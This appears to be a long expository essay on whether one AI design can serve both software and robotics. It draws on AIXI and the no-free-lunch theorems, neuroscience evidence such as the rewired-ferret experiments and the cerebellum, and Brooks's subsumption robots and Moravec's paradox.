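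The theorem also doesn't guarantee the best result in each environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger points to one banknote after another and asks "Yes or no?". Each "yes" earns the player the note, until the thirteenth, when the stranger shoots the player. An intelligent player would learn to say yes and be killed, while someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive. AIXI, too, can only choose actions based on its experience and its starting weights.

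Prediction has stronger guarantees. If a computer program generates a sequence of bits, the number of mistakes Solomonoff's method makes in predicting it is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Switching to a different reference machine changes that length by at most a constant, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so the choice of machine matters little for a predictor that sees enough data.

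Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this reassurance does not extend to AIXI. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and an arm earns an average of 0.2 by keeping still. They describe how to build a reference machine that gives most of its weight to a trap, a world that behaves normally while the arm keeps still but gives no reward ever again once it moves. In one version of their construction, AIXI assigns the trap a probability of 91%. Moving could then earn at most 0.09 on average, so the arm keeps still.

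AIXI never discovers its mistake, because the trap and the ordinary world produce the same observations as long as the arm keeps still. Unlike a predictor, which sees what happens next whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

The same construction works for any policy that a computer can follow, provided its expected reward isn't too close to zero. AIXI therefore scores close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure with some reference machines, and a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum with others. The choice of machine can also change the result of the toy calculation. If a machine had chess built in, so that chess took 1 bit and the button games took 6 and 8, the chess program would score about 0.50 and the simple learner about 0.02.

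Leike and Hutter also showed that an older result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, does not set it apart from other agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that every policy has this property, because for any policy one can describe an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. In 2012 Hutter had argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. Three years later he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

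Leike and Hutter agree that these machines would be unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator from the ordinary machine doesn't exclude them, since the biased machine in the example needs only four extra bits to run the ordinary one. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that does this, and over time its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. That may be acceptable for a software agent working on a saved copy, but a robot that experiments this way will damage physical objects.

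### The cost of computing it

AIXI's last sum requires a list of every program that reproduces the agent's history. Some programs run for a long time without output, and they might be about to print the next observation or be stuck in an endless loop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will stop. A computer could keep improving its estimate of the sum as more programs finish, but it could never determine when the estimate was good enough to act on.

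Even if someone supplied the correct weights, the number of possible futures to consider would grow exponentially, as it did for the early planners. Ten possible actions and a hundred possible observations in each cycle give $1{,}000^{20} = 10^{60}$ possible futures over 20 cycles, and a real camera can produce far more than a hundred different images.

Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. It also accepts only programs that come with a proof that they never overestimate their own reward. The time for each decision grows roughly as

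$$t \times 2^l$$

If $l$ is 100 bits, about the information in 12 typed characters, and each program needs only a microsecond, one decision takes about 40 million billion years. Hutter called this version computationally intractable.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. It replaced the set of all programs with context tree weighting, a compression method that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones by averaging over many prediction rules and favouring the simpler ones. It replaced the exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

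The resulting agent learned by trial and error, without being told the rules, to play noughts and crosses, a version of Pac-Man, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. This is a small but real success for shared design, because the agent used the same method for every game. But these games offer only a few actions, and they pause until the agent chooses its next move. The agent also considers only patterns in its recent history, so it gives up most of the generality that made AIXI interesting.

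Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm learned hundreds of arcade games by trial and error. By 2015 DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, had applied one neural-network design to 49 Atari games, training a separate network for each. The design drew little on AIXI, so its success is stronger evidence for Hutter's optimism about a single learning algorithm than for his method.

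### The no-free-lunch theorem

AIXI's advantage depends on its preference for short programs. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning, described earlier, rules out any advantage without such a preference. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved one for search, where an algorithm examines points one at a time and looks for a good value. For any two search algorithms $A$ and $B$,

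$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, A) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, B)$$

Here $f$ runs over all functions from one finite set to another, $m$ is the number of different points the algorithm has examined, $d_m$ is the sequence of values it found, and $P$ is the probability of finding that sequence. Averaged over all functions, each sequence is as likely under one algorithm as under the other, so any measure of success that depends only on those values has the same average for both.

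The smallest interesting case has three points and two possible values, 0 and 1, which gives $2^3 = 8$ functions. Let $A$ examine point 1 and then point 2. Let $B$ start at point 3, then move to point 1 if it found a 0 and to point 2 if it found a 1.

| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Values $A$ finds | Values $B$ finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
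| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each algorithm finds each of the four possible pairs twice, so both find a 1 within two attempts on six of the eight functions. The theorem also holds after one attempt, when both algorithms find 0 four times and 1 four times, and after three, when both find each possible triple once. $B$ gains nothing by adapting, because whatever it has seen, half of the remaining functions have a 0 at the next point and half have a 1.

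Now suppose that values never fall from one point to the next. Only four functions remain: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. $A$ finds a 1 in two of them and $B$ in three, because $B$ starts at the last point, where a 1 is most likely. This small amount of structure makes $B$ the better algorithm.

### Real problems are not random

The theorem matters much less if some rules are more common than others in the real world. Almost no problem drawn at random from all possible problems would have a pattern to learn. For example, at most one bit string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

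Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested whether real data differ from random data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in several sets of images and tables. The result was usually much shorter than a plain list of the answers, even including the compressed network and the code that unpacks it. Random answers could almost never be compressed this much.

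They then tested networks built for photographs on tables, including data on airline delays and clicks on web pages. They turned the tables into small pictures in which each pixel represented one column. The networks still predicted the answers well, although neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other. A mathematical bound based on the networks' preference for simple solutions accounted for most of their performance.

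Language models showed a similar preference for simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. An example of a simple sequence is 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula $i \times (i + 2)$. Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. It too produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so the preference comes partly from the network's design.

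These results are a good answer to the argument that the no-free-lunch theorem means each kind of problem must have its own learning method. They are weaker evidence about robots, because the experiments covered only tables, pictures and sequences, and none required an action. Goldblum and colleagues also note that networks like those in language models do a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out some very simple procedures.

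Wolpert argues that the theorems also help to analyse problems that are not uniformly distributed, according to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, a summary of one of his later papers. His example is cross-validation, the common practice of testing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the best. He says that without some assumption about which problems will come up, keeping the *worst* method works equally well.

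Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if 20,000 held-back examples are used to choose among 100 million methods, there is a 99% probability that the chosen method's measured accuracy will be less than 3.4 percentage points from its true accuracy. But that calculation assumes that later examples come from the same source as the held-back ones. The two sides agree that learning needs an assumption nobody can prove, but disagree about how much the lack of proof matters. An engineer can reasonably assume that the world has simple patterns, since all of science relies on that, but it is riskier to assume that the next kitchen will resemble the kitchens in the training data.

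### What this supports

The mathematics supports shared principles most strongly. Prediction, a preference for simple explanations and planning ahead are enough to define an agent for both a software terminal and a robot arm, at least with unlimited computation. For shared design, AIXI shows that one learning method can cover both domains without contradiction, though the method still needs a sensible reference machine. It doesn't show that any such method runs fast enough to be useful.

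Genewein and colleagues see a possible link between AIXI and current systems. Training a large network to predict text also trains it to compress text, so they regard this training as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, to which engineers can add planning. They describe the argument as incomplete, acknowledge that AIXI has not been the main influence on modern AI, and make no forecasts about robotics.

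AIXI has no trained weights, so its theorems don't establish either of the stronger claims, which are about one trained network. But they offer a way to think about transfer. Suppose the shortest description of a kitchen takes 4,000 bits, and 100 of those can be reused from the description of a software environment, perhaps for arithmetic. A predictor that has already learned the software environment has 3,900 bits left to learn, so the limit on its mistakes in the kitchen falls by 2.5%. If it could reuse 2,000 bits, the limit would fall by half, but no theorem gives the real size of the overlap.

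## Rewired ferrets and the uniform cortex

Human brains can both write programs and pick up cups, so their anatomy is evidence about how much the two tasks can share the same mechanisms. Most of the debate concerns the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which takes part in sight, hearing, language, planning and voluntary movement. Its layers look broadly similar in most places. Some neuroscientists have concluded that the whole sheet works in the same way, and some AI researchers have gone further, concluding that a machine needs only one learning algorithm.

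### Mountcastle's columns

In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the part of the cortex that handles touch. The neurons along each path responded to the same stimulus, such as a light touch on the skin, and he called these vertical groups columns. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found similar columns in the visual cortex, where the neurons in a column responded most strongly to lines at the same angle. The motor cortex was harder to describe this way. According to *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, neighbouring groups of cells there could move different joints.

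In 1978 Mountcastle extended the idea to the entire cortex. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the concept, explains that he took every column to perform the same operation on whatever input it receives. On this view, a patch of cortex handles vision because it gets signals from the eyes, and would handle touch if it got signals from the skin. He included movement too, writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". His anatomical evidence was a count of the neurons in narrow strips of cortex, which came to about 110 per strip almost everywhere. The main exception was the visual cortex of primates, with about two and a half times as many.

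The computer entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins built his book *On Intelligence* (2004) on this proposal. He argued that the cortex runs a single algorithm, which stores patterns and uses them to predict what will happen next. Hawkins and colleagues gave a more detailed version in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017). In their theory, a single column can learn a whole object, such as a cup, over a series of touches by combining what it senses with where on the cup it is sensing. Columns connected to different fingers can recognise the cup faster by pooling their information.

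Andrew Ng, who taught machine learning at Stanford, made the argument popular among AI researchers from about 2010. In his lectures he described experiments in which an animal's auditory cortex learned to see. If auditory cortex can learn to see, its way of learning can't be specific to sound. If the same is true of the rest of the cortex, one learning algorithm serves sight, language and movement. Researchers could then look for that algorithm instead of writing a separate program for each ability.

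Even if Ng was right about the cortex, this is an argument for shared design, not shared weights, because two patches of cortex that learn by the same rule still end up with different connections.

### The surgery and the map

Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the experiments. Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The researchers operated on ferrets one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the cortex. Without operating on the cortex itself, they cut the auditory part of the thalamus off from its usual input and destroyed the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain where many fibres from the eyes normally end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the primary auditory cortex.

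The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, from low to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990) reports that the rewired animals had a two-dimensional map of the retina there instead.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for a more specific feature of vision, the way neurons are grouped by the angle of the edges they respond to. Most neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges at one angle. Neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, and these groups meet at points called pinwheels, around which the preferred angle rotates. The study used 17 adult ferrets, six of them rewired. The researchers showed moving stripes at different angles to the animals, filmed the activity on the surface of the cortex, and recorded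 from single neurons. They also injected a tracer to find which cells connected to a given spot.

| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for one angle | Strong | About equally strong | No response to the stripes |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of cells connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Individual neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective as those in the visual cortex, but the map they formed was cruder. It had only a quarter as many pinwheels, and its groups of similarly tuned neurons were larger and less regular. The patches of connected cells were smaller than in a normal auditory cortex but tended to be larger than in a visual one. These comparisons rest on very few animals (four rewired ferrets and three normal ones for the pinwheels), but the differences in the maps were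 large enough to detect even so.

Perhaps more surprisingly, visual input had changed the wiring inside the cortex, although the surgery had only changed what arrived at the thalamus. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that the links between the two hemispheres had changed as well.

### Could the ferrets see with it?

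Stripes of activity don't prove that an animal sees anything. According to the Pallas Lab's website, Sarah Pallas began a behavioural study in Sur's laboratory and Laurie von Melchner completed it. They used ferrets with one rewired hemisphere and one normal one. The animals learned to go to one spout for a reward after a sound and to another after a light. At first, the light appeared only where the normal hemisphere could detect it. The researchers then showed it where only the rewired pathway could detect it, and the ferrets still went to the light spout. If activity in the auditory cortex always produced a sensation of sound, they should have gone to the sound spout.

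*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the control that makes this convincing. Destroying the visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side hardly affected performance, so the ferrets weren't relying on what remained of the normal route. When the experimenters then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals became very poor at detecting the light but still responded to sounds.

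Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, but they saw less sharply than normal. Pallas's laboratory later found that the rewired cortex was worse at processing the auditory input it still received.

### How far the result extends

In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean questioned whether the cortex has a single repeated circuit. Their accompanying *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) gives several reasons for caution about the ferret experiments. Researchers had redirected vision only into other primary sensory areas, which may all be similar pattern recognisers. The fibres also found their way partly by following chemical signals that the visual and auditory areas share, and these signals might not guide them into a very different area. Marcus and his co-authors knew of no published success with the prefrontal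 cortex, the region at the front of the brain used for planning.

Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. They argue that the visual and auditory areas already had similar circuits, and that the ferrets only had to detect a signal, which the auditory cortex could already do. The ferrets' ability to tell coarse stripes from fine ones suggests that they did a little more than detect a signal. But if the auditory cortex could process visual input because it already performed the same operation as the visual cortex, then Mountcastle was right about those two areas. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur suggested much the same explanation in their original paper.

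Makin and Krakauer have better evidence against the idea that any part of the cortex can learn any task. Babies who suffer a stroke around birth often have lasting problems with movement and thought, even though their brains are at their most adaptable. Language sometimes recovers well after damage to the left hemisphere, but it relies on the matching areas on the right, which already help process language in healthy people. A defender of uniformity could reply that strokes also destroy connections between areas, which can keep the surviving cortex from receiving the input it needs to learn.

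The ferret experiments show that a part of the cortex used for hearing can learn to see. A comparison of software and robotics needs a similar experiment involving the motor cortex, because nobody has shown in this way that a part used for reasoning could learn to control a hand.

### Hands and feet

In *The neocortical circuit*, Harris and Shepherd (2015) take a position between uniformity and diversity. They compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which have the same kinds of bones in the same arrangement, but in different proportions that suit hands to grasping and feet to walking. At least four-fifths of cortical neurons are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire. These fall into three main classes: those that connect areas within the cerebral hemispheres, those that send signals down to the brainstem and spinal cord, and those that send signals back to the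 thalamus. The same classes occur in sensory and motor areas, with similar connections between them, though most of the evidence comes from rodents.

Layer 4, which receives much of the input from the thalamus, varies the most. It is thick in primary sensory areas and rudimentary at best in the motor cortex. In the hearing and touch areas of rodents, input to this layer excites neurons and then inhibits them a moment later. This leaves them a short window to fire and makes them sensitive to precise timing. In the visual cortex of cats, the spatial arrangement of the inputs matters more.

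Marcus and colleagues emphasise larger differences. Some prefrontal neurons have up to 23 times as many dendritic spines (small outgrowths that receive signals) as similar neurons in the primary visual areas. Local signals in the motor cortex run mainly from upper layers to lower ones, whereas the sensory areas also have strong upward connections. Marcus and colleagues propose that the cortex contains a varied set of basic operations, like the instructions built into a microprocessor. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, the motor cortex in producing sequences and converting between coordinates, and the prefrontal cortex in working memory and variable binding. Variable binding means attaching a value to a placeholder, as when either "dog" or "cat" fills the subject of a sentence.

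They call their list a preliminary guess, and different anatomy doesn't necessarily mean a different computation. An engineer can give two neural networks very different numbers of connections and train both with the same algorithm. Douglas and Martin (2004) knew about much of this variation and still answered "an unequivocal yes" when they asked whether we could learn general lessons from cortical circuits.

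Even if the list is right, it doesn't divide the cortex into a part for software and a part for robotics. An agent that repairs a program needs variable binding to keep track of function arguments, and a robot that can follow "put the cup in the rack" needs it to do the same with a plate. Both also need working memory and the ability to carry out steps in order. A cortex like this would resemble Yudkowsky's system of interdependent organs, which is compatible with a single engine.

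More recent work has weakened the case for the column as an anatomical unit without refuting the idea of common wiring. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a philosophical paper on whether to retire or replace the term "cortical column", points out that stained tissue shows no boundaries between columns. Mountcastle had tried to solve this problem with minicolumns, narrower groups whose vertical connections were supposed to be stronger than their horizontal ones. But in one set of reconstructed neurons from cat visual cortex, 90% of the synapses (contacts between neurons) were with cells more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. Hawkins and colleagues had already accepted that cortical structure is usually continuous, and their theory doesn't need sharp boundaries.

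In 2025 a large consortium published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about half a billion synapses. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the map in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) and found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, both within and between layers and visual areas. This is good evidence for a common wiring rule across the sampled visual areas, but the sample contained no motor or prefrontal cortex.

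### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the brain, also helps control movement. People with a damaged cerebellum tend to walk unsteadily and overshoot when they reach for a cup. The cerebellum makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass, but Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2009 that it holds 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. That figure exaggerates the cerebellum's share of the brain's processing, because most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, whereas a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands. So the count alone doesn't show that evolution devoted most of the brain's processing to skilled movement, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

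Skilled movement needs prediction because feedback is slow. If visual feedback takes a tenth of a second to affect a movement, a hand moving at one metre per second will have travelled ten centimetres before the correction begins. The cerebellum learns to make the correction in advance. In the theory that David Marr and James Albus developed around 1970, granule cells carry information about the planned movement and the state of the body to larger neurons called Purkinje cells. Another fibre brings each Purkinje cell a signal when something goes wrong, and this weakens the connections that were active just before the error. In simplified form, the change in the strength $w_i$ of connection $i$ is

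$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\, e\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is how active the connection was, $e$ is the error signal and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. A connection that wasn't active keeps its strength, so the cerebellum adjusts only what could have contributed to the mistake.

Experiments support a role for the cerebellum in both correcting and timing movements. When healthy people throw balls at a target while wearing prism glasses that shift their view sideways, they miss at first and gradually adjust their aim. After taking the glasses off, they miss in the opposite direction. Many patients with cerebellar damage hardly adjust at all. Rabbits that repeatedly hear a tone before a puff of air learn to close their eyes just before the puff arrives. After damage to a small part of the cerebellum, they lose this learned blink but still blink when the air hits them.

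The brain itself may keep skilled movement apart from thought, much as some robots have a fast controller for movement and a slow one for reasoning. Or the cerebellum may be a second general learner, which specialises in learning from errors and happens to be very useful for movement. The formula supports the second reading, since nothing in it refers to muscles. The cerebellum's circuit is also more uniform than that of the cortex, and brain scans of 1,000 people by Randy Buckner and colleagues (2011) suggest that most of the human cerebellum is linked to cortical areas for functions such as planning and memory rather than movement. Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman (1998) studied 20 patients with cerebellar disease and found problems with planning, spatial reasoning and language as well as coordination, though their symptoms were usually milder than those caused by damage to the corresponding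 parts of the cortex.

Memory research supports the same conclusion. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still improved over three days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he couldn't remember having practised. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that people with similar memory loss could also learn to read mirror-reversed words, a perceptual skill. This suggested that the preserved learning wasn't limited to movement, as it had first seemed. Memory seems to divide into practised skills and remembered facts, and repairing programs and handling cups both need some of each.

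In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain's main structures learn in different ways: the cerebellum from errors, the basal ganglia (a group of structures beneath the cortex) from rewards, and the cortex by finding patterns in its input. In his scheme, each could contribute to both thought and movement. This is probably too simple, as the cortex also responds to rewards and errors, but it fits the evidence better than a strict separation of movement from thought.

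### From brains to machines

The brain is good evidence that one system can do both kinds of work, using much of the same design for each. It is weaker evidence for Ng's single algorithm, because the cerebellum and the basal ganglia appear to learn differently from the cortex. Genes also lay out the brain's areas and many of its connections before birth, so an engineer who copied only the learning rule would leave out part of what makes the brain work.

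The same evidence doesn't rule out a simpler machine. Evolution had to build on the brains of earlier animals, and neurons are slow, so a machine with faster components might need only one learning rule where the brain uses several. Hawkins's group has tried to apply the column theory directly in Monty, a system that learns to recognise simulated household objects by moving a sensor over them. Success at that task shows that the idea can work in software, but not that the cortex works this way or that the same method could learn to program.

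Evidence from brains does not support the strongest of the four claims, that a network could run a robot without any learning specific to its body. People spend years learning to use their hands, and the cerebellum keeps adjusting their movements throughout life. An engineer who adds a trained controller for a robot's arm is therefore doing something similar to what the brain does, though a different machine might not need one.

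## Rodney Brooks's robots and Moravec's paradox

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began building robots that had no cognitive engine in the usual sense. Shakey's vision, world model and planner formed a chain, so the robot could do nothing until every stage worked. Brooks instead linked sensors to motors through many short routes, and no part of the robot held a complete model or made a plan for the rest. If intelligence has to work this way, there is no single engine for software and robotics to share.

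### Layers instead of a planner

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) called his design the subsumption architecture. An engineer first builds a complete controller for one very simple skill, such as not hitting things, tests it thoroughly and never changes it. The engineer then adds a layer on top for a slightly harder skill, and all the layers run at the same time. Brooks listed eight levels of skill. The lowest three were avoiding contact, wandering, and heading for distant places, and the highest included planning and reasoning about how objects behave. By 1986 he had built the first two and part of the third.

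Each layer consists of small modules called finite state machines. A module is always in one of a few states, and it changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of Brooks's modules needed more than sixteen states. The modules share no memory and communicate only by sending messages along fixed wires.

A higher layer can take control by *inhibiting* a module's output, which blocks it for a set time, or by *suppressing* a module's input, which replaces the usual message with another. Meanwhile the lower layer keeps running, so if the higher layer fails or takes too long, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

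### Allen avoids a chair

Allen, the first of these robots, had a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes. Its controller treated every detected point as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance:

$$\vec F = -\sum_i \frac{k}{d_i^2}\,\vec u_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to point $i$, $\vec u_i$ is an arrow of length 1 towards it, and $k$ sets the strength of the repulsion. Suppose Allen has its first two layers, and a chair stands one metre away, 45 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The layout and the strengths below are invented, but the modules are Brooks's.

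1. The Wander module, in the upper layer, produces a new heading every ten seconds or so. This time the heading is straight ahead, with strength 1.
2. In the lower layer, Feelforce adds up the repulsion from everything the sonars have detected. With $k = 1$, the chair pushes Allen backwards and to the left with strength 1.
3. Avoid, in the upper layer, adds the heading and the repulsion together. The result points about 67 degrees to the left of straight ahead.
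4. Avoid sends this command to the Turn module, suppressing any command from Runaway, the lower layer's own module for moving away from objects. Allen turns and drives off past the chair.
5. A person steps into its path. Collide, in the lower layer, detects something directly ahead and sends a halt signal, and Allen stops.
6. If Avoid sends nothing more before the suppression runs out, Runaway's commands get through again, and Allen moves away from the person.

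No module contains a description of a chair or a route around it. Brooks reported that the real robot ran for several hours without a collision, although the people walking around it were careful to move slowly. Two people could herd it through a doorway by walking towards it.

Allen could still get stuck. With the third layer running, a sonar error sometimes put its destination behind a wall. The attraction of the destination and the repulsion of the wall then nearly cancelled out, so Avoid sent no command and the robot stopped. After a few idle seconds, another module started a search for a new destination, which got Allen moving again even though no module had determined that a wall was in the way.

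### The world as its own model

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, used these robots to attack Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. One of his arguments is about models:

1. A robot needs details of its surroundings that are correct at the moment it acts.
2. An internal model leaves details out and goes out of date, whereas the world itself is always complete and current.
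3. A robot can sense the relevant parts of the world often enough to act on them directly.
4. It therefore doesn't need a central model.

The other is about the reasoning engine:

1. An engine that reasons about everything in the same way needs perception to supply one description of the scene for every purpose.
2. The right description depends on the task. For reaching some bananas, it should include the positions of the boxes. For deciding whether to eat them, it should include whether they are rotten.
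3. No description suits every task, so designers can't separate reasoning from perception. They should build competence out of many specific links between sensing and action.

The argument about models depends on how good the sensors are. Gat (1998) pointed out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that a sonar pulse can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the wall disappears from the readings. A robot that remembered the wall could infer that it was probably still there. The argument about the engine also has a gap, because a general engine could use perception to get whatever description it needs, for example by checking the bananas again for brown spots.

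Brooks went further in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), concluding that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system. One objection, in lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, is that remembering, reasoning and learning from what one is told all require concepts, and therefore representations. This objection is strong for software, where an agent may have to meet a requirement that someone mentioned an hour ago and no sensor can detect.

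Brooks later complained that critics took him to reject representation altogether, as Jordanous (2020) recounts in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. He had meant to reject central, objective models of the world, but he accepted partial ones that served a particular layer. His student Maja Matarić's robot Toto even had a map. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, it assigned a module to that place and linked it to the modules for neighbouring places. To find its way, it spread a signal outwards from the destination along these links. The map was a representation by most standards, though no central program used it.

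In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that these had to be physical. He argued that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and that experiments there are cheaper and avoid many difficult but peripheral problems. Brooks would have disagreed that those problems were peripheral, but his advice to consult the world instead of a model suits Etzioni's environments well. The principle of checking the environment frequently applies to both robotics and software, though checking is more reliable in software.

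### What the robots could do

Brooks's group built a series of robots on the same plan, most of them with very little computing power:

| Robot | Hardware | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tom and Jerry | Two toy cars, each with a controller that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates | Wandered, followed moving objects and stopped short of them |
| Squirt | 50 grams, with 1,300 bytes of program | Hid in dark corners and moved towards places where it had detected noise |
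| Genghis | Six legs, 12 motors, 1 kilogram | Walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat |
| Herbert | 24 slow processors, a laser scanner and an arm | Wandered round offices collecting empty drink cans |

Herbert, the most ambitious of the robots, had behaviour modules that sent each other no messages. One module drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started to reach when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

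According to Gat, there is no record of Herbert ever completing the whole task without a mistake, and by 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. He quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who had tried the architecture and found it wasn't modular enough. Upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low layer could require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that very similar states of the world could require different actions depending on the context. Herbert's wheels, for example, might be still because it had reached a can or because a chair was blocking it. Brooks himself listed getting more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

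The robots also couldn't switch to a new task without being reprogrammed. Around 1990, at least three groups independently developed similar solutions that combined a fast controller for reflexes, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that chose which reflexes to use. Gat explains the division by what each part has to store. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer keeps a record of the past, and the planner makes predictions about the future.

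So roboticists returned to planning, but the planner no longer had to direct every movement. Brooks had shown that a robot can avoid obstacles and walk without using a reasoning engine. His evidence that a robot could do without one altogether extended only to tasks like collecting soda cans, which his robot Herbert did.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had built mobile robots and knew how slow they were. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Brooks and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made similar observations in the 1980s.

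Moravec argued that natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is a recent skill that people are still bad at. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared human calculation to ripples that can form on a deep, turbulent pool only when the water is calm. A computer calculates easily because it can have the ripples without the pool.

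Brooks made a similar argument from the timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can move around and respond to its surroundings. If he is right, building an engine for software would be only the easy part of building one engine for both software and robotics.

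### Does evolution show that movement is hard?

Brooks's dates are weaker evidence of difficulty than they look. By his own figures, almost 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, so for most of that time organisms had no limbs or eyes. How long a skill took to evolve also depends on what helped animals survive, not only on how difficult the skill was. The number of times a skill evolved may be a better guide. Biologists have estimated that light-sensitive organs evolved independently at least 40 times, while language like ours seems to have evolved once, so by this measure seeing was the easier problem.

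Brooks acknowledged that his dates could also suggest that symbols were the crucial invention, since progress sped up so much after them. He rejected this reading because robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. They did perform worse at obstacle avoidance in 1990, but planners later came back into use, which makes his reply less convincing as a general argument.

If perception and movement really are harder for machines, it could be because they require more computation or more data, or because people can't explain how they perceive and move.

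Computation was certainly part of the trouble in the 1970s. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* recalls that on computers that carried out a million instructions per second, scanning a single image took seconds and serious analysis took hours. Moravec estimated in the 1990s that the human retina processes about a million points ten times a second, and that a program would need about 100 instructions for each point:

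$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

One of those computers would have needed about 17 minutes to process each second of vision. Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and estimated roughly $10^{14}$ instructions per second. In the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) recalled predicting that ten-thousand-dollar computers would reach humanlike performance forty years after *Mind Children*, which means 2028. A graphics card that costs a few thousand dollars can already perform about $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations per second, but adding one to a robot doesn't give it human dexterity.

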